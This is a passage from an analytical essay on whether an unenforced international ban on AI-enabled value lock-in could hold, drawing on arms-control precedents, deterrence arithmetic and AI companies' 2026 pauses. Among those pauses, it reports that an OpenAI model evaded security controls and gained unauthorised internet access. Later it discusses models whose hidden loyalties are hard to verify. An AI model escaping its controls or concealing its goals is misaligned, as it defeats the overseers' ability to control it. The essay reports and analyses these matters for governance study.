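Today's informal moratorium forbids much the same act and has lasted far longer. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but only North Korea has tested in this century. *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the world passed its longest period without a nuclear explosion since 1945. This moratorium has probably lasted longer because the leading powers would gain less from testing. The United States has already conducted 1,030 tests, and the experts consulted in *Experts*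 (Losey, 2025) expected that if it tested again, other countries would follow and use the opportunity to catch up. The restraint may weaken as these incentives change. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with its rivals, and President Putin ordered preparations a week later.

### The Antarctic Treaty

Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica by the 1950s, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of British personnel who were landing to build a base. States therefore had more at stake in Antarctica than on the Moon in 1967, although the land had little economic value.

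Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions and leaves existing territorial claims as they were. No country has to renounce its claim or recognise anybody else's, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its legal position on these claims. The main consultative members may inspect any station at any time.

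A rule with this combination of features should hold, and this one has. No member has made a new claim, and Argentina and Britain both stayed in the treaty when they fought a war in 1982 over islands north of the area it covers. Unlike any of the four regimes, the freeze directly reduced the gain from a breach, because a government that built ten more bases would gain nothing in law. It also removed the fear that waiting would put a government at a disadvantage.

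Inspection contributed less to success than it may seem to have. During the test ban talks, the Soviet Union resisted inspectors on its own territory, where it had a great deal to hide, but it accepted unrestricted visits to its Antarctic stations, where it had little to hide. States may accept strong verification mostly where it is least needed, so a link between inspection and success can mislead in the same way as a link between treaties and compliance.

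Time may also make the treaty harder to keep. A 1991 agreement bans mining in Antarctica, and from 2048 any consultative member can call a conference to review how it works. Nobody has yet shown that mining there would be profitable, so it is unclear how well the ban would hold if someone found a profitable deposit.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Companies were selling these chemicals for refrigerators, aerosols and foam, so members gave up something of commercial value. The protocol restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that stay out, which made staying out costly. Poorer members received extra time to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a fund that pays the added cost of switching to substitutes. Every country in the United Nations had joined by 2009, and members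 have phased out nearly all of the chemicals the protocol originally covered.

A rule should hold when breaches are visible and the penalty is serious, and this one did. In the main known lapse, atmospheric scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although members reported almost no production. Outsiders could find the problem without entering a factory because the chemical had mixed into the air worldwide. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

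The protocol is weaker evidence for unenforced restraint than its fame suggests, because its members built the trade penalty into the treaty. The price of substitutes also fell, which made the rule easier to keep each year. The most useful feature it adds to the four cases is paying members to comply. The whaling commission offered whalers nothing for stopping, and the biological convention offered the Soviet Union no compensation for giving up a weapon it valued. A fund can reduce what a member gains by breaking the rule, but only if money can replace what the member wants.

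### Larger comparisons

Researchers have compared larger sets of cases, though none exactly matches unenforced global bans. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, studied 22 European agreements made since the First World War and counted 13 as successes, five as partial successes and four as failures. He used qualitative comparative analysis, scoring each agreement on four conditions and looking for combinations that regularly accompany success or failure. The conditions were whether great-power rivals were involved, whether the agreement capped a country's total forces, whether it demilitarised a particular area, and whether the parties delegated tasks such as monitoring to an outside body.

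No single condition was necessary for success. His scores differ most clearly between agreements that capped national forces and those that set rules about places. Eight agreements capped national forces amid great-power rivalry, and only two of them fully succeeded: the settlements after the Second World War and the one that accompanied German reunification in 1990. Seven others involved great-power rivals but set no such caps, and six of them succeeded. Those six include the demilitarisation of Spitsbergen and the Åland Islands, which has lasted about a century without outside supervision.

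Under an agreement to keep troops off an island, a rival's troops are easy to see, and a state can often do without the island as long as nobody else has it. A cap on warships or tanks affects a state's power everywhere and can become unfair as alliances and technology change. The Outer Space and Antarctic treaties resemble agreements about places, while the bans on biological weapons and nuclear tests are closer to caps. Both bans did worse when a great power wanted more than the rule allowed.

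Agreements that delegated substantially to outside bodies also succeeded more often, with eight of ten fully succeeding, against five of the twelve without substantial delegation. But the Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk agreements received identical scores on all four of Lippert's conditions, and only Minsk, which was meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine, failed. Lippert suggests that Russia was largely satisfied in Georgia, where it controlled the territory it wanted, but saw the loss of influence in Ukraine as intolerable. If so, the cases differed in the temptation to break the agreement, which his four conditions do not measure.

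Lippert's measure of success relies heavily on how long an agreement lasted and whether its parties went to war, so an agreement that nobody wanted to break can get the highest score. He observes that most of these agreements lock in the status quo to the benefit of all parties, which supports the explanation that they succeeded because the parties had little to gain by breaking them.

Other researchers have looked beyond treaties to technologies that people could have pursued but did not. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis. His examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. The reasons for holding back were often mundane, such as cost, infighting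 between agencies or a change of government. In a few cases, concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have been decisive.

Maas finds that a state gave up a technology more readily when it would take a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and offered no profit along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all. Two of these features are absent from the table of four regimes, because treaties and moratoria tend to arise when somebody is already close to doing what they forbid.

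AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three detailed cases: nuclear power, medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, here meaning using particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. The research group estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost perhaps a thousandth as much. It concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when the norms support enforceable rules. For example, a company that infected volunteers without permission would risk being fined and losing its standing with doctors.

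The study also notes who makes the decisions. Regulators are likely to be blamed for approving something that goes wrong but get little credit for approving something useful, so they lean towards refusal. The whaling vote was similar, since most of the governments that voted for the ban had no whalers. At Asilomar, the people making the rules wanted to do the research, and they kept the strict pause short.

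Norms within a small profession can also break quickly. A prominent journal editor broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and two years later the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. AI Impacts acknowledges that the main weakness of its cases is that no particular actor may have been able to capture the enormous benefits. Developers may have little incentive to build a technology worth a trillion dollars to the world if they would earn little from it.

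### What these comparisons cannot settle

Most of these cases are famous, which distorts the sample. Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and broken treaties but mostly forget proposals that nobody built. Restraint may therefore be more common than it looks. However, a forgotten project may simply have been a bad idea, and counting it as restraint would exaggerate how often people give up something they want. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* mentions a longer list of plausible cases that AI Impacts has not yet investigated.

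The judgements in the table are also rough, and reasonable people could disagree with several of them. Someone who thinks falling demand would have ended most whaling anyway would credit the moratorium with a much smaller effect. Changing that one entry would remove the best evidence that outside penalties on a state go with success. The three further cases help a little, but their outcomes were well known before anyone made the prediction, so they are a weaker test than a forecast would be.

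The record leaves out secret breaches entirely, as it long left out the Soviet weapons programme, and the record of the present test moratorium may have a similar gap. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an American official said a magnitude 2.75 tremor on 22 June 2020 was a secret Chinese nuclear test. China denied it, and a Washington research centre found no conclusive evidence of an explosion. The international monitoring body had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test, but its head said its network can only observe explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT.

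## Why the threat of punishment may do less against lock-in

Outside penalties worked in the earlier cases because those they threatened still needed something from others. Japan wanted to keep fishing off Alaska, and American biologists would soon have to apply for grants. An actor that had locked in its values might need nothing from anyone, and its breach might be impossible to undo.

### The arithmetic of one final breach

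The whaling moratorium has remained in force despite the killing of roughly 1,100 whales a year, and it still spares many others. But if the first successful breach of a ban on lock-in were final, its members would have to avoid every breach, and the chance of that falls quickly with more actors and more years.

Suppose that ten actors are capable of lock-in, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking the rule in any given year. (These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real ones.) Ten actors over a hundred years make 1,000 occasions on which someone might break it. If the chances are independent, the chance that nobody does is

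0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The ban would probably fail within a century, even though each member would keep the rule for a thousand years on average. Over a thousand years, the chance of no breach falls to about one in 22,000. Each member's yearly chance of a breach would have to be about one in 950,000 for the ban to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting through the 10,000 years of reflection MacAskill imagines.

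The actors' chances of breaking the rule are probably not independent. A crisis might tempt several actors at once, and each might break the rule because it feared that another was about to. If all ten always kept or broke the rule together, there would be only a hundred occasions for failure in a century, and the chance of no breach would be about 90 per cent. Clustering helps in this calculation because the first breach is final, so later ones do no further harm. In practice, mutual fear would probably also make each actor more likely to break the rule, which could cancel the benefit.

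The risk might also fall over time. If each actor's yearly chance of a breach started at 0.1 per cent and halved every decade, the ban would have about an 82 per cent chance of never failing. If the risk stayed constant, however small, failure would become almost certain over a long enough period. A very long reflection would therefore need members whose temptation kept shrinking, and most of the danger would come in its first few decades.

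If others could stop nine out of ten attempts, the chance of getting through a century without a successful breach would rise from 37 to about 90 per cent. If they could also reverse the breaches they failed to stop, the ban would resemble the whaling moratorium, under which each violation does limited damage and members can respond to it. Even if a completed lock-in were final, its early stages might be reversible. In MacAskill's example of lock-in escape velocity, voters or rivals could still remove the government during its first ten years, but they would have to act while the breach still looked minor.

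### When success puts a violator out of reach

The inequality used for the earlier cases, G < pL + C, assumes that others would still be able to impose the loss L after discovering a breach. Let s be the chance that the breach succeeds, meaning that it leaves the violator beyond punishment. The violator then enjoys the gain only if it succeeds and suffers the loss only if it fails, so it keeps the rule if

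sG < (1 − s)pL + C.

With the earlier figures of 100 for G, 300 for L and 10 for C, assume that everyone would notice the attempt, so that p is 1. If the actor thinks it has an even chance of success, the left side is 50 and the right side is 160, so it holds back. At an 80 per cent chance, the left side is 80 and the right side is 70, so it goes ahead. The two sides are equal at just under 78 per cent. Tripling the penalty to 900 raises this to only 91 per cent, and no penalty would deter an actor that was certain of success, which only its own scruples, C, could restrain.

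The philosopher Fin Moorhouse applies this reasoning to great powers in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). He considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve very rapidly, partly by doing AI research themselves. One country might come out of it with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that lets it keep getting its way against everyone else. Moorhouse argues that sanctions and a bad reputation would not deter a country that could gain such an advantage by breaking an agreement.

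*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a report on how the United States could reassure its rivals, gives two reasons why the threat to a country's reputation might be weak. A country with overwhelming power might not care how others dealt with it later. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefited. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still do the country some harm, because it could have prospered and been admired but would instead have to rule as a tyrant. They doubt that the prospect of this harm alone would make a promise credible.

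They also stress that a decisive advantage may not be possible. A country with the best AI would still have to prevent its rivals from retaliating with nuclear weapons, which would require several difficult technical achievements at once. If no lead in AI can prevent retaliation, L remains large and ordinary deterrence still works. But an actor decides based on its own estimate of s. A government that wrongly believed it could escape retaliation might attempt lock-in anyway, much as He Jiankui edited embryos because he misjudged how other scientists would react.

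### Keeping rivals within each other's reach

Moorhouse suggests several ways to keep an agreement in force under these conditions. One is to prevent any single breach from being decisive. Two powers would grow in step, keeping roughly the agreed shares of power and resources, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast. They would then face a long series of small temptations instead of one enormous one. This would work only if each side can observe what the other has, growth is balanced enough that neither can break away in one move, and both care about their future dealings.

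The 1972 treaty on missile defences used a similar principle, since it left both superpowers open to retaliation. Rivals in AI might likewise keep some means of disabling each other's systems, so that a country would need a much larger lead to make a breach worthwhile. Moorhouse worries that this balance could be too fragile, because a country might build up the decisive technology in secret. Balanced growth lowers s only while nobody makes a sudden breakthrough that the others miss.

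Governments could also use AI to bind themselves. A country might give AI systems control over retaliation, so that they would retaliate even after doing so had stopped being useful. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was a crude version, designed to allow a nuclear response after an attack had killed the leadership. Moorhouse imagines a more measured system that would answer a small breach with a small penalty. Each country could even install systems able to damage its own assets if its government broke the agreement, and let the other side inspect those systems.

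Such a system would already be inside the violator's territory, so punishment would not depend on others who might be too weak to impose it. But the other side would have to know that the system did what its builders claimed, and that they had no hidden way to switch it off. A jointly built enforcer, which Finnveden and colleagues also propose, would avoid some of this mistrust. Moorhouse observes that everyone would normally try to capture a body strong enough to police the great powers. Moorhouse hopes that AI enforcers could be made tamper-proof, but nobody has yet built an AI system that reliable.

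A more modest deal would expire, or would cover only certain resources. Two powers might agree on resources likely to be useful within twenty years, then negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after thirty years, and Moorhouse suggests that this helped its signatories agree when they did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. An expiry date limits the damage from a bad agreement, but it also gives each side a date by which to become stronger. A side that is stronger by then can demand better terms, and that prospect may start the race the deal was supposed to prevent. Moorhouse is unsure whether any combination of these measures would work, though he is more hopeful than not.

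### How a dominant power might prove its restraint

Patell and Guest consider a harder case, in which the United States obtains powerful AI well before anyone else. By "restraint" they mean a decision by the United States not to threaten other countries' survival even when it easily could. They think it would have a selfish reason to make its restraint credible, because a rival that expected to be at its mercy might attack while it still could, even at the risk of nuclear war. Preventive war is a terrible way to enforce a ban on lock-in, but it is the one punishment that a future hegemon cannot escape by succeeding, because it comes before the success.

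A penalty for breaking a promise may look serious today but be trivial to a country whose economy and army AI has transformed. Intentions also change. A president who sincerely promises restraint will leave office, and a sincere government may find domination more attractive as it becomes feasible. Rivals have to judge what an American government will want in circumstances that no government has experienced.

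A state approaching a decisive advantage could not reassure its rivals much by making a sacrifice in advance. In arms control, a sacrifice can distinguish a peaceful state from an aggressive one, because the aggressive state loses more by making it. But a state that planned to crush its rivals once it had a decisive advantage would gain even more than a peaceful state from keeping them calm until then, so it would willingly make the same sacrifice.

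Patell and Guest see more promise in having a country put up something valuable that it loses if it breaks its word. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would keep or destroy them after a breach. For example, American companies could run a large number of AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that had the power to seize them, and use them remotely every day. This arrangement could last indefinitely, because the United States could benefit from the chips without getting them back.

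Any deposit Congress would agree to today might be worth very little to a country with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest briefly suggest depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to get them back. An aggressive country might also take its deposit back by force. The holder could destroy the assets as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike the holder and its main target at the same time.

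Changes to domestic law would be easier to arrange. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, which would give opponents a chance to object. The law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day, so this definition might not cover it.

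The strongest assurance would come from AI systems that were unable or unwilling to help crush another country, whoever gave the order. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse particular requests reliably, and rivals would have to check that no secret system lacked the safeguard. Each system would also have to pass the refusal on to the successors it helped build. Patell and Guest warn that a technique that could preserve respect for sovereignty through many generations of AI could preserve badly chosen or malicious principles just as well. If so, perfecting this assurance would create one of the main tools for lock-in.

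They remain more optimistic than this list of difficulties suggests, because rivals may not need complete reassurance. A rival that doubts a decisive advantage is possible, or expects to catch up within a few years, might need only a little extra confidence to decide against war. This reasoning is sensible for preventing a war in the near future, but it helps less with a ban on lock-in, which has to hold when the advantage turns out to be real and lasting.

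### Agreeing while nobody knows who will win

If punishment becomes useless once somebody has won, rivals have a reason to agree before then. Moorhouse compares this to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before lightning strikes. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise accepted the ban on claiming the Moon before either knew who would land there first.

He illustrates the benefit with two powers that each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will keep 1. He assumes that each power's satisfaction, or utility, rises with the logarithm of what it controls, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In base-ten logarithms, winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0, so the gamble averages 2, which is the utility of 100 units. Each power should therefore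 be willing to trade the gamble for a guaranteed 100 units, and an equal split would give it 5,000.

The possible gain from sharing shrinks as one power becomes more likely to win. With even odds, the two powers would together accept as little as 200 guaranteed units in place of the gamble, which leaves 9,800 to share. If one power has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it will require at least 3,981 units and its rival at least about 2.5, which leaves 6,016. At 99 per cent, only 879 are left. The favourite will accept an equal split if its chance of winning is at most about 92 per cent.

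Moorhouse derives from this a general reason not to wait. Today's odds should already reflect everything both sides know, so neither can expect them to move in a particular direction. Suppose the odds are even today and tomorrow will shift to 90 per cent for one side or the other, with equal probability. The average forecast is still 50 per cent, but the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever way the odds move. A power already ahead may want to hold out because delay could improve its bargaining position, but its rival can offer it a larger share of today's surplus.

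The size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumption that value grows logarithmically with resources. For a power that valued its ten-thousandth unit as much as its first, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 certain units, so it would have no reason to accept 5,000. Ordinary governments are probably closer to Moorhouse's assumption, since most of what they want for their citizens does not require a galaxy's resources. But a movement that wanted to spread its values as widely as possible might value each additional star as much as the last. Such a movement would be among the most likely to attempt lock-in and the hardest to satisfy with a share.

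Negotiating early also does more to get an agreement signed than to get it kept. Both powers might accept an equal split when the odds are even, and one might later find that it has a 99 per cent chance of winning outright. Under the same assumptions, that chance is worth as much to it as a guaranteed payoff of about 9,120 units, compared with the 5,000 it has promised to accept. Without balanced growth or some form of self-binding, that power would have good reason to break the agreement.

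### Binding people before they have reflected

Early deals would settle some of the questions the long reflection is meant to keep open, an objection Moorhouse takes seriously. Someone might trade away a claim on future resources because they cannot imagine wanting so much, and later see the good they could have done with those resources. In the 1990s the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares in the national wealth. Many people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about shares, sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A bad bargain over the resources of the solar system could be much harder to recover from.

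He proposes safeguards, such as limiting people to committing perhaps a tenth of their future claims, or allowing an impartial body to cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it. The second safeguard needs a judge who can tell a foolish decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly, and it needs the side that benefited to accept the cancellation, which brings back the problem of enforcement.

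Moorhouse summarised his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), where some readers proposed alternatives. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on the general principles of an exchange and trusting wiser people in the future to work out fair terms. This would leave more room for reflection, though the stronger side could more easily reinterpret a vague promise. Another reader wanted the United States and China to build one superintelligence together, with each country having some influence over it, because two separate camps might threaten or fight each other. Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries could cooperate that closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do so safely.

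An equal division of resources could also be a form of lock-in. If each power used its half to fix its own values permanently, all powerful actors would hold one of two sets of values, which meets Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in. Moorhouse prefers two systems to one because people could compare them and trade, which is an advantage over rule by a single autocrat. But to protect a long reflection, the agreement would have to keep each side's values open to change as well as stop either side from conquering the other.

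### What AI companies gave up in 2026

AI companies' recent conduct is evidence of how much restraint competitors will accept when no authority compels them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it weakened the promise so that it no longer had to pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It later made another pledge to slow down. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, this pledge applied only if every rival did the same. Both conditions reflect the prisoner's dilemma, in which a party that restrains itself is worse off if the others do not.

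Calls for a slowdown became more common that summer, including a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", from employees of leading AI companies. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but called the comparison imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

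Companies did stop some work on their own. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one evaded security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, not because of any incident but to improve security and alignment (how well the model's goals match what its developers intend). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it to make later models more capable.

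In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up half of its lead. Anthropic limited the setback by continuing smaller research projects during the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

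Outsiders can do little to check these claims. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough to resume. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus for a stock market listing. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the blog accepts that the company postponed something. Investors did not punish Anthropic for slowing down. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of Amodei's announcement, though index funds were also due to buy them that day.

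Amodei hopes that a responsible company can put pressure on its rivals. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies become much more interested in a practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. Scarce researchers thus impose a mild outside penalty, much as funders and colleagues put pressure on biologists in 1974. Mowshowitz likes the effect but objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself. The penalty would weaken if AI systems replaced the researchers who now impose it.

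The companies do not think voluntary restraint is enough. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading American developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next. OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose ground to those that hurry. It proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

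A domestic law would not bind other countries. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Companies' restraint so far is consistent with his view, because they have accepted delays of weeks or months and remained able to compete.

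These measures limit how fast companies develop AI or how much risk they take, but none of them forbids lock-in. A company could observe them all and then help a government fix its values forever. The nearest thing to a commitment on the subject is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), in which the company says that people should keep control over their own future and that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control. The promise addresses the danger that AI systems will take over, but MacAskill's permanent constitution depends on AI systems that do exactly what their owners want. Better human control over AI would make that kind of lock-in easier unless another rule restrained the people in control.

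## What a rule against lock-in could forbid, and whether breaches could be seen

A rule to restrain the people who control AI would have to specify which acts it forbids. MacAskill accepts in his Forethought essay on lasting influence that there is no sharp distinction between lock-in and other events with very long effects. He thinks the American founders may already have shaped the far future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and then builds AI-enforced institutions on the liberal ideas in its constitution. A ban on every act that might shape values for a very long time would therefore have covered the drafting of that constitution, and would cover much ordinary lawmaking about AI today.

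Lock-in can also build up in stages, as in MacAskill's "escape velocity" example, so there may be no single moment to forbid. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden and colleagues add that a group might become surer of its values along the way. Its values could end up fixed without anyone deciding to fix them, and a court would struggle to say when the breach happened.

Similar words have caused trouble before. States still dispute how much use of the Moon amounts to "appropriation", Japan killed whales for three decades under permits for "scientific" research, and the Soviet Union passed off a weapons programme as "peaceful" medicine. Each word describes a purpose or a result, and the actor under suspicion was the first to interpret it.

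Drafters can avoid some of this by naming something that outsiders can measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes this approach to AI safety. It suggests that an agreement would ideally restrict dangerous AI directly, but researchers understand safety too poorly to define the danger, so it instead limits the computing power used in a model's initial training. Such a proxy is easier to check, but it will forbid some harmless acts and miss some harmful ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper not formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that proof of compliance with a technical limit does not show that the limit deals with the underlying problem.

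### No claiming space by getting there first

In Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests promoting an international understanding of the Outer Space Treaty that clearly outlaws "seizers keepers", meaning taking unowned resources and keeping them simply because one got there first. Article II gives this reading some support, since it rules out appropriation by use or occupation as well as by formal claim. A company that stationed machines on an asteroid forever and kept everyone else away would struggle to defend doing so. But the most valuable resource in the solar system is sunlight. The billionfold gain in energy that MacAskill worries about comes from the sun's total output, and it is unclear whether a country that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would have appropriated anything or merely used it.

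His Forethought essay on practical measures lists more precise versions. Governments could cap the quantity of space resources anyone may use, require multilateral approval, or agree to restrictions that start only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's economy. With a trigger like this, nobody has to give up anything now, but activity the rule isn't aimed at could set it off. *Space governance*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, values the private space industry at just over $300 billion and cites a forecast of more than $1 trillion by 2040, roughly 1 per cent of today's world output. Much of that would probably come from satellites serving customers on Earth, which have nothing to do with seizing asteroids.

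Other states could see much of what this rule forbids, because launches are conspicuous and radar can follow what rockets carry. An actor trying to claim everything at once would also first have to build solar collectors on a vast scale in space. MacAskill estimates that sending small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take minutes or hours of the sun's total output, and one hour of that output is more than 100,000 years' worth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A smaller grab would be easier to miss. A probe that copies itself from local material might need to reach only a few stars, and 80,000 Hours warns that such launches could be difficult to reverse.

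MacAskill proposes an exemption that depends on a launch's purpose, which observers cannot tell from seeing the launch. He suggests that new laws or treaties could allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only when someone has verified that it is for science and not for acquiring resources. The whaling convention has a similar exemption, under which governments issue permits to their own fleets. Verification by outsiders would be stricter, but a probe that can study a distant planet may also be able to mine it. Without any exemption, the rule would forbid a successor to the Voyager probes. If it covered the solar system too, it would forbid the sale of lunar ice, which several countries' laws now expressly permit.

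MacAskill thinks someone could probably add a clause about distant stars without much resistance. 80,000 Hours suggests this is because governments care little about gains in the very distant future, so they can be generous about them. The Outer Space Treaty was easy to agree on for much the same reason.

### No AI-enforced constitution that nobody can amend

Another rule would forbid giving AI systems the power to enforce a constitution that people cannot change. This comes closer to forbidding lock-in, but the wording would have to allow some ordinary practices. Germany's constitution puts certain principles, including human dignity, beyond amendment. AI companies train their models to follow written principles that users cannot alter, and MacAskill wants AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. The rule would have to forbid only the combination of an unchangeable text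 and machines strong enough to make resistance hopeless. A state could reach that combination gradually, by adding a few machines to its police force each year.

A ruler could also comply with the rule formally and still lock in its values. The whaling moratorium has an amendment procedure, but a minority can block any change. MacAskill expects that people will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and probably those of their biological children. A regime could then design citizens to approve of its constitution, so that they would never want to amend it even though they could vote freely to do so.

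Foreign governments could read the constitution and perhaps count the police robots, but they would find it much harder to learn what those robots would do if a legislature voted for repeal.

### No permanent commitment where a temporary one would do

MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless their members renew them. Thomas Jefferson had made a similar argument to James Madison, writing that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living generation. MacAskill adds that the term could end after computers had performed a certain amount of computation, rather than after a number of calendar years, which might suit a period when AI systems think and act much faster than people.

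His main example, the satellite network Intelsat, shows how a temporary arrangement can work. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the interim agreements of 1964 allocated votes by each country's expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. Its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent beyond the American share, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

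In return for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them later, and it expected the permanent terms to be less favourable to itself. It convened the first conference in February 1969. After two more conferences and a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia, the members agreed in May 1971 on a text that took effect in February 1973. The new agreements capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, however much the country used the network. They also transferred management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself over a period ending in 1979.

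A dominant state thus gave up a privileged position roughly on schedule, which is rare. But it had set up the network partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed foreign governments to build ground stations or let Americans build them. A country that AI had made self-sufficient would have less need to keep its partners happy. The interim terms also lasted almost nine years, including four after talks began, and a member that benefits from a temporary arrangement may have reason to negotiate slowly.

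Anyone can check whether a treaty contains a renewal clause, so in theory this is the easiest of the candidate rules to monitor. If it applied to everything, it would also forbid more conduct that people value than any of the other rules would. The Biological Weapons Convention is meant to last indefinitely, and few governments would want it to lapse every 19 years. Finnveden and colleagues think some basic human rights might deserve very lasting protection. They also cite a footnote in *The Precipice* where Ord suggests locking in the minimisation of lock-in, which would itself be a permanent commitment.

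The condition "where a temporary one would do" allows such exceptions, but somebody has to decide when it applies. MacAskill narrows the problem by listing questions he thinks people are not yet wise enough to settle, such as which rights AI systems should have and how to use the resources of space. He suggests that the governance of a project to build AGI might be another. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which borrows heavily from Intelsat, aims to avoid locking in major decisions "where possible", so whoever runs the project would have to make the same judgement.

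### Why launches are easier to police than values

Rockets, power stations and chip factories take a long time to build, and other countries can photograph them. MacAskill therefore thinks agreements to limit how many chips or power stations each country builds in a year are more feasible than laws to slow improvements in software. An AI system's values are even harder to observe, because they are somewhere in the numbers that make up the model, and a model loyal to the law may behave the same in everyday use as one loyal to a particular leader.

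Baker and colleagues divide verification into several tasks. Inspectors would need to confirm that a country had trained and used its declared models as it claimed, that it had accounted for the use of its known data centres, and that it had no hidden ones. Power meters and devices that intercept data between chips could help with these checks, since they concern machines and records. Inspectors would also have to show that the declared models had the properties the agreement required. For a ban on lock-in, that would mean determining a model's goals.

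The working paper covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Changing the behaviour of a finished model can take far less computing power than training it. A government could therefore respect every limit on large training runs and still change whom its police systems obey.

### What audits of hidden behaviour have found

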